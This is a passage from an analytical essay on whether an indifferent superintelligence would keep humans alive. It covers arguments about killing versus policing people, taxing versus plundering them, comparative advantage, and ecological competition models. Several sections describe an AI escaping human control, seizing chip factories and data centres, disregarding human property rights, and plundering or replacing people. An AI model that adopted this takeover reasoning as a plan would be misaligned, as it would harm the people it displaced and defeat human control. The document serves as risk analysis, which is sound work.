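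There is some evidence that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict, and an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the groups in these studies were far closer to each other in strength than humans and a superintelligence would be.

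Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to AIs of moderate power, for which war with humans would be risky and expensive. They accept that rights would make no difference to an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no losses and needed nothing from it. They think such an AI would have to be extremely powerful, with cheap weapons that left the world's resources intact and worked too fast for people to destroy their own property out of spite. An agent that can harvest stars is probably that powerful.

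Legal rights could therefore help people survive the years before abundance, but they could also shorten that period. An AI that can own property can grow rich and buy the means to become stronger. Salib and Goldstein suggest that AIs should lose their rights if they use their wealth to become more dangerous to humans. The threat of losing rights deters an AI only while it still has something to lose by ignoring the courts.

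### Removing people or policing them

People can be dangerous to a stronger agent even if they could never defeat it themselves. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a humanity that has just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to take people apart than to build a monitoring system that could stop them despite their attempts to evade it.

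Carl Shulman replied in the comments that an AI society could assign several superintelligent police to every human. The energy needed wouldn't be large compared with what human bodies use, and would be far less than a trillionth of the AIs' resources. The police would need only the secure machines that the AIs already used everywhere else.

A rough calculation supports him on the energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so five guards as efficient as brains would use 100 watts, as much as the person they watched. If each guard needed a kilowatt instead, five guards for each of 8 billion people would use $4\times10^{13}$ watts. That is a ten-trillionth of the Sun's output but twice the world's present energy use. An agent with a Dyson swarm could easily supply this much power, but one that had only just escaped human control could not.

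Soares describes an early AI, soon after its makers have shown that they can build one, while Shulman assumes an established AI civilisation. Paul Christiano also distinguished the two cases. He thought that a weak AI might find it hard to make people harmless without killing them, but that for a very powerful one the extra effort would be negligible.

Even an early AI might be able to seize the factories that make advanced chips instead of killing or watching everyone. It could also seize the large data centres, because existing chips would keep working for a while. This would take much less effort than watching 8 billion people, and it would leave alive the workers the AI still needed.

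The remaining risk is harder to estimate than the energy. Christiano claimed that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it much below one in a billion. For an agent with one star and linear utility, a one in a billion chance of losing everything is an expected loss about twice as large as leaving the Earth its sunlight, so Christiano's figure is reassuring only if the inconvenience would be much smaller than total loss. It probably would be, since a rival built in secret on a guarded planet would start with very few resources. One sceptic of policing doubted that even an AI with a trillion times as much computing power could treat a smaller rival as barely a nuisance.

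The police would also have to succeed for as long as people lived. For the total risk to stay within one in a billion over five billion years, the chance of failure could average no more than about $2\times10^{-19}$ a year. The same sceptic imagined that, over vastly longer periods, somebody might work out in their head how to build a superintelligence and find a place to run it that the police had missed. But the danger would fall as the agent spread, because a rival starting from the Earth couldn't quickly reach colonies thousands of light-years away.

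Removing people wouldn't make an agent completely safe, because its own machines could still fail or turn against it. It would need guards against them anyway, so Shulman thinks guarding humans as well would add little. Gans's argument applies here too, since powerful guards might turn on the agent that made them. But if the agent couldn't trust its machines to guard people, it couldn't safely use them to kill people either.

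Shulman's reply shows that policing people takes few resources, but not that it takes fewer than killing them. An indifferent agent gains nothing from guarding people, so it would still kill them if that used fewer resources over the long run. The low resource use matters for an agent with a slight preference for human survival. The hypothetical agent in the ledger above values human survival at eight ten-billionths of its resources. If it owned only the Sun's output, that share would power five one-kilowatt guards per person thousands of times over, but so small a preference still wouldn't justify accepting a one in a billion chance of losing everything.

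## When the weaker side's work is worth keeping

An indifferent agent would have a reason to feed and guard people if it gained more from their work than from using their land and energy for something else. Thompson gives the most detailed argument that it would. He imagines an AI that tries to make as many paperclips as it can and gives human welfare no weight. It needs zinc that people own, which it can buy or steal. Thompson starts with people who can still punish a thief, then takes away their advantages one at a time.

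### Punishment and flight

Suppose the AI gains 10 by stealing the zinc and 2 by buying it, and loses 5 if people punish it, for instance by cutting its electricity. People lose 6 if they let the theft pass, but only 4 if they recover the zinc and punish the AI. The AI knows they would therefore punish it, so it buys. If they lost 8 by punishing it, they would let the theft pass and the AI would steal. In any such game, the threat works only if people lose less by carrying it out than by letting the theft pass. An AI could avoid punishment by stealing so little at a time that no single theft was worth punishing.

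Thompson next considers an AI that is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. People can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory, so the local AI may do better by taking only part of the zinc each year. This protects people only if a rival would take less. Thompson suggests that a rival might be kinder or need less zinc, but he also acknowledges that rivals might collude. People also cannot take their land with them, so an AI that wanted the land more than the zinc would gain when they left.

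### A ruler with a stake in its subjects

People who cannot leave depend on what the economist Mancur Olson called a ruler's "encompassing interest". A ruler who securely holds a territory loses by ruining the people in it, because they will have less to take later.

Thompson turns this into a condition on the AI's patience. Let $S$ be what the AI gets in the first year if it plunders everything (not the security risk, as in the ledger), and $s$ what it gets in each later year from people who have lost their reason to produce. Let $T$ be the yearly take if it taxes them lightly enough that they keep producing, and $\delta$ the yearly discount factor. Taxing forever is worth $T + \delta T + \delta^2 T + \dots = T/(1-\delta)$, so the AI prefers it to plunder when

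$$\frac{T}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \delta \;\ge\; \frac{S-T}{S-s}.$$

With $S = 10$, $T = 4$ and $s = 1$, the threshold is $6/9$, or two-thirds, so an AI would prefer plunder only if it discounted the future by more than 50 per cent a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, taxing is worth 44 and plunder 20.

The AI must be much more patient to prefer taxing people to plundering them if they have built up large stocks. If a first raid brought in 100 instead of 10, the AI would tax them only if it discounted the future by less than about 3 per cent a year. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But a long life doesn't make an agent care about the distant future, and an AI that might lose control of its subjects has a reason to take what it can now. With the original figures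 and a discount rate of 10 per cent, the AI would plunder if it saw more than a 27 per cent chance each year of losing control.

In Thompson's model, a powerful AI plunders if it cares only about the short term. This is awkward for some AI safety researchers, who hope that short-term goals will make AIs less inclined to seek power. Thompson also accepts that a patient ruler might enslave people. It would then give them food, healthcare and education as long as these raised their output, so people would coexist with it but be assured of little beyond survival.

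### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last case, the AI gets only one chance to take anything, so it has no later income to protect. He borrows the solution from Peter Leeson's study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. People stop making more zinc than they need and offer to make extra if the AI pays in advance. The AI can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet, so it has to pay or go without. If buying the zinc is worth $E$ to the AI and ignoring people is worth $I$, the AI pays when $\beta E \ge I$, where $\beta$ is the discount factor for the wait. With $E = 5$ and $I = 4$, it pays if $\beta$ is at least 0.8.

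The game ends when people deliver the zinc, so the AI cannot take its payment back. In practice, it could take back anything people had not already used up, as they would have with food or medicine. People would also have to hold out together against an AI that might force them to work.

Thompson also assumes that the AI would gain less by robbing people who live at subsistence than by ignoring them, since it could use the energy and attention better elsewhere. That is reasonable if all they have is a little zinc, but they also occupy land and use sunlight, and an AI might want both.

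### Replacing the workers

Thompson concludes that people lose everything only if they can't punish the AI, can't leave, and face an AI that is impatient. His AI has no option of removing people and putting machines in their place. Suppose that doing so costs $K$ once and yields $M$ in every later year. The AI also seizes everything people own in the first year, so replacing them is worth $S - K + \delta M/(1-\delta)$. Taxing is at least as good when

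$$T \;\ge\; (1-\delta)(S-K) + \delta M.$$

The table keeps the earlier figures and sets $K = 15$ and $M = 6$.

| Discount factor | Discount rate | Tax | Plunder | Replace | Best for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 8 | 11 | 1 | plunder |
| 0.7 | 43% | 13.3 | 12.3 | 9 | tax |
| 0.8 | 25% | 20 | 14 | 19 | tax |
| 0.9 | 11% | 40 | 19 | 49 | replace |
| 0.99 | 1% | 400 | 109 | 589 | replace |

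In Thompson's model, the more patient the AI is, the safer people are, but once the AI can replace them, this holds only up to a point. With these figures, the AI taxes people if its discount factor is between 0.67 and 0.82. Above 0.82, it replaces them, because it is patient enough to spend 15 now to gain an extra 2 every year.

If people yield at least as much in tax as machines would yield in their place, taxing is still better at every level of patience above the original threshold. Almost nothing else matters to a very patient AI, since $K$ is paid once and $M$ comes in forever. If machines yield more, the AI will keep people only if replacing them is very expensive. At a discount factor of 0.99 and with $M = 6$, $K$ would have to be at least 204, or 51 years of tax. Early on, while the AI still depends on human industry, $M$ may be close to zero, which makes taxing much better, but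 people are in danger once robots improve enough for $M$ to exceed $T$.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares applies the same test. In his view, an AI stops trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. He thinks that cows have survived partly because humans can't yet turn a cow's matter into something humans find more useful, and that their numbers may collapse when lab-grown meat improves.

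Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI. He expects it to have little reason to steal, and says that if its activities harmed people as a side effect, people might bribe it to do less harm. The worse the harm, the larger the bribe they would be willing to offer. But a bribe has to contain something the AI wants, and by assumption a self-sufficient AI wants nothing that people make. People could offer it land or sunlight instead, though it could take those anyway.

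### Comparative advantage

Thompson expects human work to stay worth taxing because of comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other things to make it than another party would, even if it is worse at making everything. An AI might be better than people at producing zinc and still leave the job to them because its computing power would be worth more in designing spacecraft.

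Yudkowsky explains the principle in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| Country | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. But Freedonia could make 22.5 buns in the time it takes to make 10 hot dogs, while Sylvania could make only 15 buns in the time it takes to make 10 hot dogs, so Sylvania gives up fewer buns for each hot dog. If Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, each ends up with 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for less work than if it had made them all itself.

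Two sides can both gain from trade even when one is far more productive than the other. Suppose a machine can make 1,000 hot dogs or 3,000 buns an hour, and a person can make one of either. The machine's owner gives up three buns for each hot dog made, while the person gives up only one, so both gain if the person sells hot dogs to the owner for between one and three buns each. In a ten-hour day, the person can earn up to 30 buns. But if grain from the plot where the person lives would make 1,000 buns a day, an AI that can take the plot gains far more by clearing it than by trading.

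Yudkowsky objects that the gains from trade are real but not guaranteed to cover the weaker party's upkeep, because the usual arithmetic is based on the assumption that everyone's labour will continue to exist. He gives the example of Europeans and Native Americans: "Their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on."

David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage shows that two countries do better by trading than by each being left alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that this comparison is the problem, because a stronger side may not leave the weaker one alone. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still have each country make what it was relatively best at, but whether the Portuguese gained would depend on him, since they could no longer refuse. *On comparative advantage and AGI* likewise treats the principle as a guide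 to who should do which job, which is not enough to secure anyone a good life.

### What a person's keep could power instead

Figures from earlier sections give a rough idea of the gap between wages and upkeep. Farming uses about a third of the world's land, or some 6,200 square metres per person. Land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight per square metre a day, so solar panels that are 20 per cent efficient would generate about 140 kilowatts on that plot. If a machine that can do a person's job runs on one kilowatt, the plot that feeds one person could run about 140 such machines day and night. People who lived in shelters and ate food grown under lamps would need only about 12.5 kilowatts each, enough to run a dozen machines.

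The one-kilowatt machine is an assumption, and some jobs may take a machine far more power. An AI would pay a person no more than a machine would cost for the same work, so people could earn enough to live on food grown under lamps by doing jobs that would take a machine more than about 12.5 kilowatts.

Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* expects people to keep finding such jobs because scarce computing power will lead machines to specialise in routine tasks, leaving people the tasks that depend on judgement, physical presence and improvisation. The argument holds while computing power is scarce. A reply to *What about the horses* objects that AI workers are easy to copy, because a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce, and a new AI worker about 20 minutes. The copies need chips to run on, but industry that doubled every year would supply them long before another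 generation of people grew up. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also expects human comparative advantage to be confined to shrinking areas, mainly physical work and work whose results are hard to measure.

Human help can even be worth less than nothing. A commenter on the essay about horses imagines a toddler offering to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. The toddler's time is free, but the cook has to supervise and may lose the ingredients.

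### Horses that no longer earned their feed

England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution and more than ever before. Railways had taken over long-distance haulage, but horses still ploughed fields, pulled wagons and worked in the mines. The internal combustion engine then replaced them quickly, and by 1924 there were fewer than two million. *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, a web page, quotes an account that says there was always some wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but that it would not have paid for their feed. The same happened in the United States. *You are not a horse* reports that the number of horses there rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920. By 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left on farms.

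Demand for horses had risen through a century of new machinery, so anyone who judged their prospects from that trend in 1900 would have been badly wrong. For the same reason, it is little comfort that past technology has left people with plenty of work. In 1966 the economist Wassily Leontief used the horse's decline to warn about human jobs. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* notes that his warning seemed to be coming true in 1982, when American unemployment passed 10 per cent, but that the long rise in unemployment ended then.

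*You are not a horse* argues that comparing people to horses skips several steps, such as how well AI can really substitute for people. Horses basically had one job, but people can change jobs and use new tools, including the machines that replaced the horse. Cheaper upkeep could also help. Tractors reduced the demand for hay, and farmers might have kept their horses if feed had become cheap as fast as horse work lost its value. But cattle and sheep could eat the hay instead, and stabling and the farmer's time stayed expensive. An AI might make human food and housing much cheaper, but for people to keep up, those costs would have to fall faster than the cost of the AI's own machines.

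Horses didn't die out, however. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* says, without giving a source, that the American horse population hit a low of 4.5 million in 1959 and is now about 6.65 million. People mostly keep horses for pleasure, so in the ledger's terms $V$ has replaced $W$.

### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that this is a poor comparison because ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, carrying glue into cracks or chasing off other insects. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost $3 in sugar, and Grace guesses that $5 would be enough to attract them. From the speed at which ants strip a carcass, she estimates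 that such a colony could clear about 70 grams of crumbs a day, enough to keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean, which is work that human cleaners do for around $35 an hour.

So the colony's work would easily be worth more than its upkeep. Grace thinks people don't hire the ants because they can't tell them what they want or promise them anything in return. Even a deal as simple as "leave the house and we won't kill you" would benefit both sides. An AI could talk to people, so it wouldn't face this obstacle.

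Grace's argument removes one reason to expect no trade, but the subsistence problem remains. Ants would be worth hiring because they need little and can work in places that people can't reach. People need far more than ants do, and an AI could build machines of any size. Grace thinks AI will probably come to do everything people do, though not necessarily by the time it becomes very powerful. She thinks people may still be useful in some niches for a while.

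She also notes that a creature with no skills can still offer to get out of the way. But as in Fearon's model, an AI would give no more in exchange than it would lose by using force, and it would get the land either way.

### When rents rise faster than wages

Markets could price people out of their living space without any violence. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, treat human work as a large number of small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do each. Machines can do every task below a threshold, and the threshold rises over time. If there is an upper limit to how complex human tasks are, machines eventually do all of them and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. If there is no limit and enough very complex tasks remain, wages can rise forever.

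Korinek and Suh simulated how automation could affect wages. When machines took over all tasks within 5 or 20 years, output grew up to ten times faster than usual, but wages collapsed. In another scenario, machines rapidly took over many tasks while a long tail of harder ones remained. Wages fell at first but recovered once investors had built enough machines to make human workers scarce again. If society reserved enough jobs for people, such as judge or priest, wages would keep growing even after machines could do everything, but an AI indifferent to people would have no reason to reserve any.

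*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms as well as tasks. In the model, once AIs are good enough at coordinating with one another, large AI firms can undercut every human employer, and human wages fall to what people could get outside those firms. If the alternative is living off the land, what they could get depends on whether they still have land.

Land and minerals make matters worse, because nobody can produce more of them. A simple model shows why. Suppose that people and machines do the same work on a fixed area of land, that there are $N$ workers of both kinds together, and that output is $A\sqrt{N}$, where $A$ measures technology. In a competitive market a worker earns what one more worker would add, so the wage $w$ and the rent $r$ for the whole area are

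$$w = \frac{A}{2\sqrt{N}}, \qquad r = \frac{A\sqrt{N}}{2}, \qquad \frac{w}{r} = \frac{1}{N}.$$

If machines multiply the workforce a hundredfold, a wage rents a hundredth as much land as before. Better technology (a higher $A$) doesn't change this, because it raises wages and rents in the same proportion. If $A$ also grew tenfold, a worker could buy as many goods as before, but rents would be a hundred times higher. People need a certain amount of space, food and energy to live, and they could be unable to afford it even if other goods were cheap.

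*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes a similar shift in which wages, computers and robots become cheaper relative to housing, energy and food. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that if people came to make up a smaller part of the market, businesses might stop maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive. These outcomes aren't certain. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) argues that rents may rise sharply or hardly change, depending partly on whether cheaper production frees resources that can be used to bid for whatever stays scarce.

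People who own land gain from higher rents. The person whose plot could yield 1,000 buns a day might lease half of it and live well on the rent without working. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites Barnett's estimate that wages have about a 33 per cent chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and 67 per cent within a century. Even if wages fall that far, he thinks people might still do well, because they could live on what they own.

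But owners may sell their land to AIs. AIs could earn more from it than people could, so they would offer high prices, and owners who cared less about the distant future would be tempted to accept. A law against such sales would keep some living space for humans. People use up energy, so they would need a permanent right to a yearly supply of it.

Such a law works only if the AI obeys it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that a human economy and an AI economy on the same planet may conflict over energy, land and minerals, and that a capable enough AI may then ignore human property rights. It makes an exception for an AI economy that operates entirely in space.

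### What abundance does to the value of work

Moving into space would lower the price of land on Earth, since machines would need it less, but it would also lower the price of human work. Let $p$ be what a kilowatt is worth to the AI. The plot that feeds one person is then worth about $140p$, and the work of a person who does the job of a one-kilowatt machine is worth about $p$. An AI with logarithmic utility that went from using all the Earth's sunlight to using the Sun's whole output would value each kilowatt about two billion times less. The plot and the work would both become trivial to the AI, but the plot would still be worth about 140 times as much as the work.

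Abundance therefore makes people cheaper to keep, but it also makes their work less of a reason to keep them.

If the AI has plenty of machines and energy but still needs human workers for tasks that only people can do, abundance makes those workers more valuable, as in Korinek and Suh's scenarios where wages recover. Even then, the AI has a reason to keep only as many people as those tasks require, and an agent that can run machinery around a whole star probably has few such tasks left.

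## Population models of competition for the same resources

In earlier sections, the stronger agent compares its options before it takes anything. But a stronger population can also displace a weaker one without anyone deciding to, if both keep growing until they have used up the available resources. Ecologists have studied this kind of competition since the 1920s. In their models, a weaker population can die out in a resource-rich environment even though nothing attacks it.

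### Two populations that crowd each other

A population living alone on a fixed supply of resources grows fast at first and then levels off at its carrying capacity, the largest number that the supply can sustain. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra extended this to two competing populations. With 1 for the stronger population and 2 for the weaker, the equations in *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) amount to

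$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = r_1x_1\left(1-\frac{x_1+a_{12}x_2}{K_1}\right), \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = r_2x_2\left(1-\frac{x_2+a_{21}x_1}{K_2}\right),$$

where $x$ is a population's size, $r$ its growth rate when small and $K$ its carrying capacity. The number $a_{21}$ compares the burden that one stronger unit, such as a machine, puts on the weaker population with the burden of one more of the weaker population's own members. If $a_{21}$ is 0.5, two machines take up as much of what people need as one extra person does. The number $a_{12}$ does the same for the burden on the stronger side.

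Both populations survive if each can grow from small numbers while the other is at its carrying capacity. The weaker population can do this if $a_{21}K_1 < K_2$, and the stronger one can if $a_{12}K_2 < K_1$. If the stronger population's carrying capacity is 1,000 and the weaker one's is 10, the weaker population survives only if each member of the stronger population slows its growth less than a hundredth as much as one of its own members does. The table shows the weaker population's final size if $a_{12} = 1$.

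| Stronger side's capacity | Weaker side's capacity | $a_{21}$ | Weaker population in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.005 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.005 | 50 |

A tenfold increase in the stronger population's capacity wipes out a weaker population that would otherwise have survived, because survival now requires the burden per unit of the stronger population to be below a thousandth. If both capacities grow tenfold, the condition for survival doesn't change. Abundance therefore helps the weaker population only if that population shares in it. The condition doesn't include growth rates, so a slow-growing stronger population is eventually as dangerous as a fast-growing one.

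*Effects of niche overlap on co-existence, fixation and invasion in a population* (2019) describes how the outcome depends on the starting numbers if each population slows the other's growth enough. People outnumber machines today, so they might be able to keep machines rare permanently. But if the environment can support 1,000 machines or 10 people, each person would have to slow the machine population's growth more than 100 times as much as another machine would.

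### Tilman's rule for a single resource

The Lotka–Volterra equations take the burdens as given. The ecologist David Tilman asked how they arise and tracked the resource itself. Let $R$ be the amount that lies unused at any time. Each member of population $j$ adds $g_jR$ new members a year, and a share $d_j$ of the population dies, so the population holds steady when

$$R = R^*_j = \frac{d_j}{g_j}.$$

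If more than $R^*_j$ of the resource is left, the population grows and consumes more. This continues until consumption equals renewal and growth equals mortality (*Ecology theory disentangles microbial dichotomies*, 2023).

Suppose two populations each lose 10 per cent of their members a year. For each unit of unused resource, the stronger one grows by 5 per cent a year and the weaker one by 1 per cent. Growth therefore balances losses at 2 unused units for the stronger population and 10 for the weaker one, and these amounts are their $R^*$ values. Living alone, the weaker population leaves 10 units unused, five times what the stronger one needs. If the stronger one arrives, it grows until only 2 units are left unused. The weaker population then grows by 2 per cent a year but loses 10 per cent, so it shrinks by 8 per cent a year until it dies out.

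If the supply is a thousand times larger, the stronger population ends up about a thousand times larger too. The amount left unused is still 2, and the weaker population still shrinks by 8 per cent a year. When populations compete for one limiting resource, the one with the lowest $R^*$ excludes the others, however large the supply. According to *Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems* (2018), Volterra showed in 1928 that two species can share a single resource only if their ratios of hunting rate to death rate are exactly equal.

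In some models with many species, the supply of resources can affect how many species survive. *Biodiversity and robustness of large ecosystems* (2018) derives the $R^*$ rule for such an ecosystem, but also describes a case in which every species survives at one level of supply and half disappear when supply falls slightly.

A market can produce the same result as Tilman's rule. With the figures used earlier, the 6,200 square metres that feed one person could power about 140 one-kilowatt machines, so each machine needs about 44 square metres of land for its solar panels. If such a machine can do a person's job, and its owners keep building more until each machine earns only enough to rent its 44 square metres, a person on the same wage could rent only 44 of the 6,200 square metres they need. If more land became available, the owners would build more machines, and the wage would still cover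 the rent on only 44 square metres.

Tests on small organisms have mostly supported the rule. *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* reports that about 75 per cent of tests in one review supported Tilman's theory, and that 23 of 25 studies of phytoplankton (microscopic drifting algae) supported it strongly. There is less evidence from land plants. *Differences in Light Interception in Grass Monocultures Predict Short-Term Competitive Outcomes* notes that researchers had tested the rule on land plants almost entirely with soil nitrogen at one site, Cedar Creek in Minnesota. A later model of the Cedar Creek grasses, in *Multiple Mechanisms Required to Predict Grass Community Composition*, needs other mechanisms as well as the rule.

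### What fertiliser does to a grassland

Fertiliser experiments are close to a direct test of how abundant resources affect weaker competitors. *Trait‐Mediated Competition for Light Underpins Plant Diversity Loss Under Eutrophication* (Tan, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on 48 small plots in a Tibetan Plateau grassland with 40 to 50 plant species per square metre. For three years, the researchers gave some plots nitrogen, some phosphorus, some both and some neither. In half of the plots, they also hung lamps about 12 centimetres above the ground to light the plants growing beneath taller ones, and in the other half they hung the same lamps wrapped in foil.

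Adding nitrogen alone reduced the number of plant species by 5.2 on average, while adding phosphorus alone made no clear difference. Adding both reduced it by 8.0 and raised the total weight of plants by 142 per cent, most of it grass. The light reaching the lower plants fell by 93 per cent. Lamps restored the lost diversity in the fertilised plots but made no difference to the number of species in the unfertilised ones.

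The fertiliser had ended a shortage of nutrients and created a shortage of light, which tall plants intercept first. Similarly, if energy became plentiful for machines on Earth, they could multiply until something else that people also need ran short, such as land or the planet's ability to shed heat.

*Local nutrient addition drives plant diversity losses but not biotic homogenization* (Chen, Blowes and colleagues, 2025) compared unfertilised plots with plots given nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium every year at 72 grasslands on six continents. Overall, the fertilised plots had fewer species, both individually and when counted in groups of three, and native species declined more than introduced ones.

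Some losses also persist after fertilising stops. At Cedar Creek, ecologists have fertilised plots since 1982 with up to 272 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year. *Prolonged Nutrient Enrichment Slows the Recovery of Biodiversity and Productivity* (He, Barry and colleagues, 2026) reports that diversity recovered within a decade after ten years of fertilising at low to moderate rates, but was still low two decades after ten years at high rates. However, at Rothamsted in England, plots that had received nitrogen for over 130 years have regained species since it stopped in 1989, and *The electronic Rothamsted Archive (e-RA), an online resource for data* reports that some have recovered to the level of plots that never received any.

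Adding nitrogen did not always reduce the number of species. In *Nitrogen Deposition Shifts Grassland Communities Through Directly Increasing Dominance of Graminoids*, three years of added nitrogen favoured grasses in a Tibetan meadow without changing the number of species. In *Response of aboveground biomass and diversity to nitrogen addition*, added nitrogen significantly changed the number of species in only one of five fields in Inner Mongolia.

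Competition for light doesn't explain the loss of species at every site either. Eskelinen, Harpole and colleagues (2022), in *Light competition drives herbivore and nutrient effects on plant diversity*, used lamps in a German pasture. In 2017, fertiliser cut the number of species there by 9.3 per cent, and the lamps offset the loss of diversity. In 2019, fertiliser cut the number by 12.7 per cent, and the lamps no longer helped. *Long-Term Nitrogen Addition Leads to Loss of Species Richness* attributes losses on a temperate steppe to dead plant litter and more acidic soil, though Tan and colleagues found no change in acidity in their plots.

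These experiments support the claim that abundant resources can harm weaker competitors, but the harm was usually partial. Even the plots in Tibet that received both nutrients kept most of their species throughout the three-year experiment. Plants that die out in a plot can also return from the surrounding meadow, whereas people confined to one planet would have no outside population to replace them.

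More food can also endanger a population that a stronger one lives off, an effect ecologists call the paradox of enrichment. In some of the models in *Enrichment Paradox and Applications* (Feng and Li, 2020), extra food for the prey makes the numbers of both prey and predators swing between very high and very low. When numbers are low, a drought or a disease could wipe out either population. Feng and Li say that nobody has yet found a clear example in the field. An AI that lived by taxing people would be a predator of this sort, but it could plan how much to take.

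### What lets a weaker population survive

Two populations can coexist if a different resource limits the growth of each. For plants that compete for soil nutrients and light, *Elevated carbon dioxide is predicted to promote coexistence among competing species* gives the rule that a species able to live on less of both outcompetes the other. If one species can live on fewer nutrients and the other on less light, both can survive. In Tilman's theory, coexistence also requires each species to use relatively more of the resource that limits its own growth. More generally, the number of species that coexist at steady population sizes can't exceed the number of resources that limit them.

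Machines don't eat or breathe, and people don't need silicon, but both can use land. If machines took the land on which people grow food, leaving people all the oxygen wouldn't help them. Whatever resource limits human numbers, people could coexist with machines only if they could live on less of it than machines can, or if machines ran short of something else first.

Living in separate places can also help. Suppose a habitat consists of many patches, and the stronger population takes over any patch it reaches. It spreads at rate $c_1$, and disasters empty patches of either population at rate $m$. The stronger population ends up with a share $1-m/c_1$ of the patches. The weaker one survives in the gaps only if it spreads at a rate

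$$c_2 > \frac{c_1^2}{m}.$$

If the stronger population colonizes patches at rate $c_1 = 0.2$ and both populations die out of patches at rate $m = 0.1$, the stronger one holds half of the patches, and the weaker one has to spread more than twice as fast to survive. Weeds can survive this way by reaching new patches before better competitors arrive. People probably couldn't, because the stronger agents could send small self-copying probes, which would spread faster than any ship carrying people.

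A refuge lets the weaker population survive without having to keep moving. In the example with a burden of 0.02, the weaker population died out. If it had a refuge with room for three that the stronger population never entered, three members would survive, no matter how many of the stronger population lived outside. The refuge protects them only as long as the stronger population can't enter or doesn't want to.

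Changing conditions can also let competitors coexist. *Periodic temporal environmental variations induce coexistence in resource competition models* (2022) shows that two species can survive on one resource if regular changes in the environment favour each in turn. *Competitive exclusion and coexistence in a model with age-structured resource* (2026) lists seasons, delays and differences between places among the possible reasons why the strongest competitor doesn't always win. An agent that managed its own surroundings would probably smooth out such changes, because an unsteady supply of resources would be inconvenient.

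Finally, the stronger population might stop growing before it reaches its carrying capacity. With a burden of 0.02 per unit, the weaker population survives if the stronger one stays below 500. If the stronger one stops at 400, the weaker one keeps two of its ten places. Outside pressure can hold the stronger population back. In the German pasture, fencing out the sheep cut the number of plant species by 12.5 per cent, because sheep keep taller plants from shading the rest. A superintelligence without rivals would face no such pressure, so weaker agents would survive this way only if it limited its own growth.

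### The case for separation

*Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* predicts that a superintelligence and people would coexist by using different resources in different places. The superintelligence would want things that people can't use or even understand (the paper invents names for them, such as "hyperwaffles"), and would make them in orbit, on asteroids or deep in the ocean. People would go back to crafts, farming and care work, and later generations might feel as if superintelligence had never happened.

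The author argues that smarter agents want different things, noting that bacteria "value" carbon while people value money and love. A reader replied that people have needed vast amounts of farming and strip-mining to satisfy their higher values. This is a strong objection because agents compete for the resources they use, whatever they make from them. Making hyperwaffles would still take energy and matter, and the machines that made them would give off heat.

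The argument that the two sides can live in different places is better. The burden $a_{21}$ is an average over all the stronger units, so units that live far away and block no sunlight lower it. Suppose 50 machines live on Earth and burden people by 0.1 each, while 950 live in space and don't burden them at all. The total burden is 5, which leaves people half of their ten places. If the population in space grows to a million, the total burden is still 5. More resources for the stronger side therefore don't harm the weaker side if all the extra units live where they don't burden it.

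However, something has to keep the number of machines on Earth at 50. If Earth could support 200 machines, a population that grew wherever it could would reach 200, however many machines were in space, and people would die out. Bardi's treeline stays in place because trees can't grow above it, but machines can run both on Earth and in space.

The reader who brought up strip-mining also objected that an agent that starts on Earth can get resources more easily there. The author answered that resources elsewhere aren't much harder to get, and that people could make Earth's resources harder to extract. But even a small difference could matter while machines are multiplying. If industry doubles once a year on Earth, an agent that grows a hundredfold in space at a 10 per cent slower pace would get there eight months later, as calculated earlier.

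The author accepts that the argument would fail if the superintelligence faced shortages early on, if some irreplaceable resource existed only where people live, or if its goals required things that people value. An agent that starts on Earth would almost certainly face early shortages. One reader suggested that such an agent might block out the Sun for a year or ten to get the computing power it needed to learn how to do without other biospheres. The author agreed that the transition would be extremely dangerous and said that separation is a possible end state, but that there is no guarantee of reaching it safely.

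The paper also suggests that people should aim to be as adaptable as the organisms that have survived even the harshest human farming, such as weeds and rats. Many species that needed the original forest or grassland have died out under such farming.

### How long plenty can last

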